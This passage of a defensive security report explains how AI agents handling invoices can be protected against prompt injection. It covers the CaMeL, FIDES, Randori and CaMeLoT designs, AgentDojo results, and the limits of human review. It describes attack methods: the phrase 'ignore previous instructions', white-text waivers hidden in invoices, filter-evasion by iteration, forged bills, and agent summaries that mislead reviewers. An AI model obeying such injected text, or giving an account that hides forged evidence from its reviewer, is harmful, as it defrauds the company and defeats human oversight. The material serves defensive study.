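The trial measured clicks on links that could have led to stolen passwords or harmful downloads. It did not test whether anyone would approve a false invoice, which takes longer and often involves other people. The results are therefore indirect evidence about decision attacks, but they show that a brief lesson changes little in a busy workplace.

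Other trials have had mixed results. Ho and colleagues describe a 15-month experiment with 14,000 employees in which the trained group did worse than the untrained one. In a later, smaller experiment, training helped slightly, but warning people about the consequences of failing worked equally well. The content of the training may matter too. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) summarises a 2017 trial in which a lesson based on mindfulness protected people better than a list of rules against a fake request for their university password ten days later.

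In *Think First, Verify Always*, Aydin (2025) tested the three-minute lesson mentioned earlier. He randomly assigned 76 people to a lesson on reasoning independently before relying on AI and checking important information with an independent source, and 75 to a lesson of the same length on software updates, backups and passwords. Everyone then answered 18 questions about invented situations. The first group averaged 65.3% and the second 57.4%, a difference of about one and a half questions.

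The gain was largest on ethical questions, at 16 points. On questions about noticing threats, such as recognising an AI-written phishing email, it was 4.2 points, which could easily be due to chance. The lesson also taught the principles that Aydin used to mark some of the answers, so part of the gain may come from participants learning how those answers would be marked. He gave the test only once, on the day of the lesson. According to earlier research reviewed by Ho and colleagues, gains on security quizzes can disappear within one to five months.

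### Why filters cannot settle the matter

The usual first defence for an AI agent is a filter that looks for instructions in incoming text. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that language models lack a boundary between instructions and data. Developers can train a model to detect attacks, to give its owner's instructions priority, or to notice marks around outside text, but none of these methods creates that boundary. He concludes, as OpenAI did the same month, that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated".

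Blocking known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" is especially weak, because an attacker can express the same request in many other ways. More advanced filters learn from past attacks, but an attacker who can see their verdicts can keep revising the text until something passes. Anthropic's probes, for example, made an attack tool that learned from its failures much less successful, but did not stop it. If a second language model checks the first, the attacker can try to mislead both.

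David C advises developers to assume that some attacks will succeed and to limit the damage with ordinary software rules. He writes that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model. He also cites a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model reading someone's information should have no more privileges than that person. This resembles Biba's low-water mark policy. Under this rule, an agent that had read a supplier's invoice could do only what the supplier may do. It could not approve a payment, but it could still prepare a recommendation for someone else.

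### How CaMeL keeps text from choosing actions

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, allows an agent to do more than this. It separates the model that plans from the model that reads. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe the design, which would work as follows at the invoice desk:

1. A *privileged* model sees the company's request and a description of the available tools, but no invoices. It writes a plan as a short computer program. The plan might be to read the invoice, find the order, look up the delivery in the warehouse's records, and pay the account in the supplier's record if everything agrees.
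2. An ordinary program, the interpreter, carries out the plan and operates the tools.
3. When the plan needs a fact from the invoice, the interpreter passes the text to a *quarantined* model. This model has no tools and can only return a value in a fixed format, such as an amount in dollars.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with the people who may read it. Anything that it computes from the value inherits the label.
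5. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks the labels against the company's policies. A policy might forbid payments to an account number that came from an invoice.

If the invoice contains white text claiming that a manager has waived the delivery check, the quarantined model may treat the claim as true, but it can't remove the check from a program that the other model has already written. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the design to teams of agents, calls this property control-flow integrity. Untrusted data may affect which branch of the plan the agent follows, but it can't add a new branch.

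*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that uses labels more flexibly. The FIDES planner chooses one action at a time. When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES stores the text under a name and shows the planner only that name. The planner can pass the text to another tool without reading it, or have a quarantined model answer a question about it. If the planner reads untrusted text directly, FIDES marks everything the planner does afterwards as untrusted and can block important actions such as payments.

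### The price of the guarantee

Researchers usually test these systems on AgentDojo, a set of 97 office tasks in simulated applications, into which they insert hidden instructions. The table shows results for its 16 banking tasks. The first three rows come from Costa and colleagues, and the others from *The LLMbda Calculus* by Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), who retested CaMeL and built their own agent, Randori. The two groups used different models and counted attacks differently, so only rows from the same group are comparable.

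| System | Model | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | GPT-4o | 98.8% | 48 |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | GPT-4o | 37.5% | 0 |
| FIDES with label checks | GPT-4o | 52.5% | 0 |
| CaMeL without policies | GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL with policies | GPT-5.2 | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 75.0% | 2 of 432 |

Strict policies stopped every attack but also prevented much of the useful work. One reason is that several banking tasks require the agent to read a file, such as a bill, and act on its contents. A policy that forbids untrusted text from influencing a payment blocks these tasks even when the bill is genuine. Randori avoids this by letting its planner declare in advance that certain untrusted data are acceptable for a particular use. The gap between Randori and CaMeL without policies could be due to chance,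 since there were only 16 tasks.

Garby and colleagues also separated the effects of the plan and the labels. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed a tool that the plan would never have used, so writing the plan first was generally enough, but the labels mattered in the other 47.

The guarantee also depends on the software tracking labels without gaps. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL treated an untrusted value as trusted once the program had inserted it into a longer text. They used a proof checker to verify that their own system follows its labelling rules.

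CaMeLoT, another successor, checks the whole plan before the agent does anything. A company could write a rule such as

Always(pay ⇒ delivery confirmed)

which means that in every possible run of the plan, the agent must have confirmed the delivery by the time it pays. The software translates the plan into a diagram of all its possible steps and searches for a path that breaks the rule. If it finds one, it returns the path to the planner, which can try to correct the plan. On the 97 AgentDojo tasks without attacks, CaMeLoT completed 51 and CaMeL 49.

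CaMeLoT can also enforce a procedure when the person giving the orders has been misled. In one test, a user told the agent that a colleague suspected a computer was compromised and that time was short, and asked it to disconnect the computer without the approval. CaMeLoT rejected the resulting plan, while a simplified version of CaMeL allowed it. The same kind of rule could have stopped an agent at Arup from paying on the instructions of an employee who believed the fake chief financial officer.

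Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen are harder to protect, because they normally decide each click after seeing the result of the last. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write out the possible situations in advance. The plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with about four for AgentDojo, and kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker could still steer the agent between branches, for instance with an advertisement that looked like a cookie notice. Comparing the screen with the page's code, or asking a second model, made this harder but did not rule it out.

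### When the answer is the attack

In both successful attacks on Randori, the user asked the agent to read a file and pay the bill it contained, but the attacker had replaced the bill with a false one. The agent followed its plan correctly. Such attacks are the main threat to an invoice desk, but Garby and colleagues consider them beyond what information-flow defences can prevent, and note that CaMeL's developers had excluded them from their threat model.

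Costa and colleagues give a milder example, in which an agent summarises three emails and sends the summary to a colleague. The planner never reads the emails, so they can't make it contact anyone else. But an email could still cause the quarantined model to write an empty summary. The company could block the agent from sending anything based on untrusted text, but that would also block summaries of outside emails.

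FIDES can limit this influence by restricting the quarantined model to a yes-or-no answer, which carries one bit of information. One bit is too little to convey a new instruction or a stranger's bank account number, but it is enough to decide whether to approve an invoice. A restriction that almost eliminates data leaks may therefore do nothing to prevent a false verdict. Choosing one of *n* options takes log₂ *n* bits, so an attacker who controls four bits can pick the winner among 16 job applicants.

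The company can reduce this remaining risk by asking the quarantined model only for the order number and then looking up the delivery in the warehouse's records. If it asked the model whether the chairs arrived, the answer would depend entirely on what the supplier wrote. The supplier can still give a wrong order number, but it cannot add a delivery to the records. This method works for an invoice because the company has its own evidence, but it does not work for a CV or a research paper, where the document itself is most of the evidence.

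### A person who sees only the agent's account

Many companies require a person to approve the agent's important choices. Costa and colleagues warn that frequent approval requests can cause fatigue and expose the person to deception. If an agent processes 200 invoices a day and a proper check takes two minutes, the reviewer needs six hours and forty minutes a day to check them all.

More time would not help a reviewer who sees only the agent's account. Suppose the agent accepts a forged delivery note and writes, "Order matched, delivery confirmed, $12,000 due." Even a careful manager would find nothing wrong with that sentence, so the manager's approval adds no evidence, like the second source in the table that always copies the first. The approval may even do harm, because other employees will assume that someone has checked the delivery. Even when the evidence is available, the agent can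 narrow the reviewer's attention, as happened with the people who looked only at the product their shopping agent had picked.

A useful review needs evidence that did not pass through the agent. The manager could see the warehouse's count beside the invoice and decide before reading the agent's recommendation, following Aydin's advice to think first. To give the manager enough time for each review, the company could send only the exceptions, such as invoices with a missing delivery record or a new bank account. Ordinary software, not the agent, should select those exceptions. Otherwise, an attacker who misleads the agent can also prevent the invoice from reaching the manager.

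### The defences at the invoice desk

The table applies these defences to the invoice desk. The costs will vary from company to company.

| Defence | What it guarantees | Main cost | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed invoices | The holder of the supplier's key sent the invoice | Every supplier must set up a key | The supplier's own lies |
| Warehouse count before payment | The supplier's word alone cannot prove a delivery | A few minutes per delivery, and some late payments | Faulty goods, and services that nobody can count |
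| Call-back for new bank details | An email alone cannot redirect a payment | About $10 per change | A new supplier whose phone number came from the fraudster |
| Daily limit on payments to new accounts | A maximum loss per day | Some honest suppliers wait | Losses below the limit, and payments to established accounts |
| Staff training | Nothing | Staff time | Any message persuasive enough |
| A plan that the agent cannot change | Text in an invoice cannot add or remove a step | The agent completes fewer tasks | False values that the plan uses |
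| Human review of exceptions | Nothing, though it adds a second judgement | Several minutes per exception | Evidence that misleads both the agent and the reviewer |

A supplier who hides a waiver of the delivery check in white text fails because the agent's plan still includes the check. A false delivery note fails because the warehouse has no matching record. An outsider who emails new bank details fails when the company phones the real supplier to confirm them. The company can start with the warehouse count and the call-back. They work equally well for a clerk and an agent, and they don't require anyone to recognise a lie.

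The supplier that asks for a $50,000 deposit and sends accurate accounts for last year passes every check because it signs its own documents, uses its real bank account and owes no delivery yet. The company can still reduce how much depends on its judgement of those accounts by paying the deposit in five instalments of $10,000, each after the supplier has completed part of the order. The company can then lose at most $10,000 if the supplier closes. However, some honest suppliers need the whole deposit to buy materials, and will refuse the order or charge more for it.
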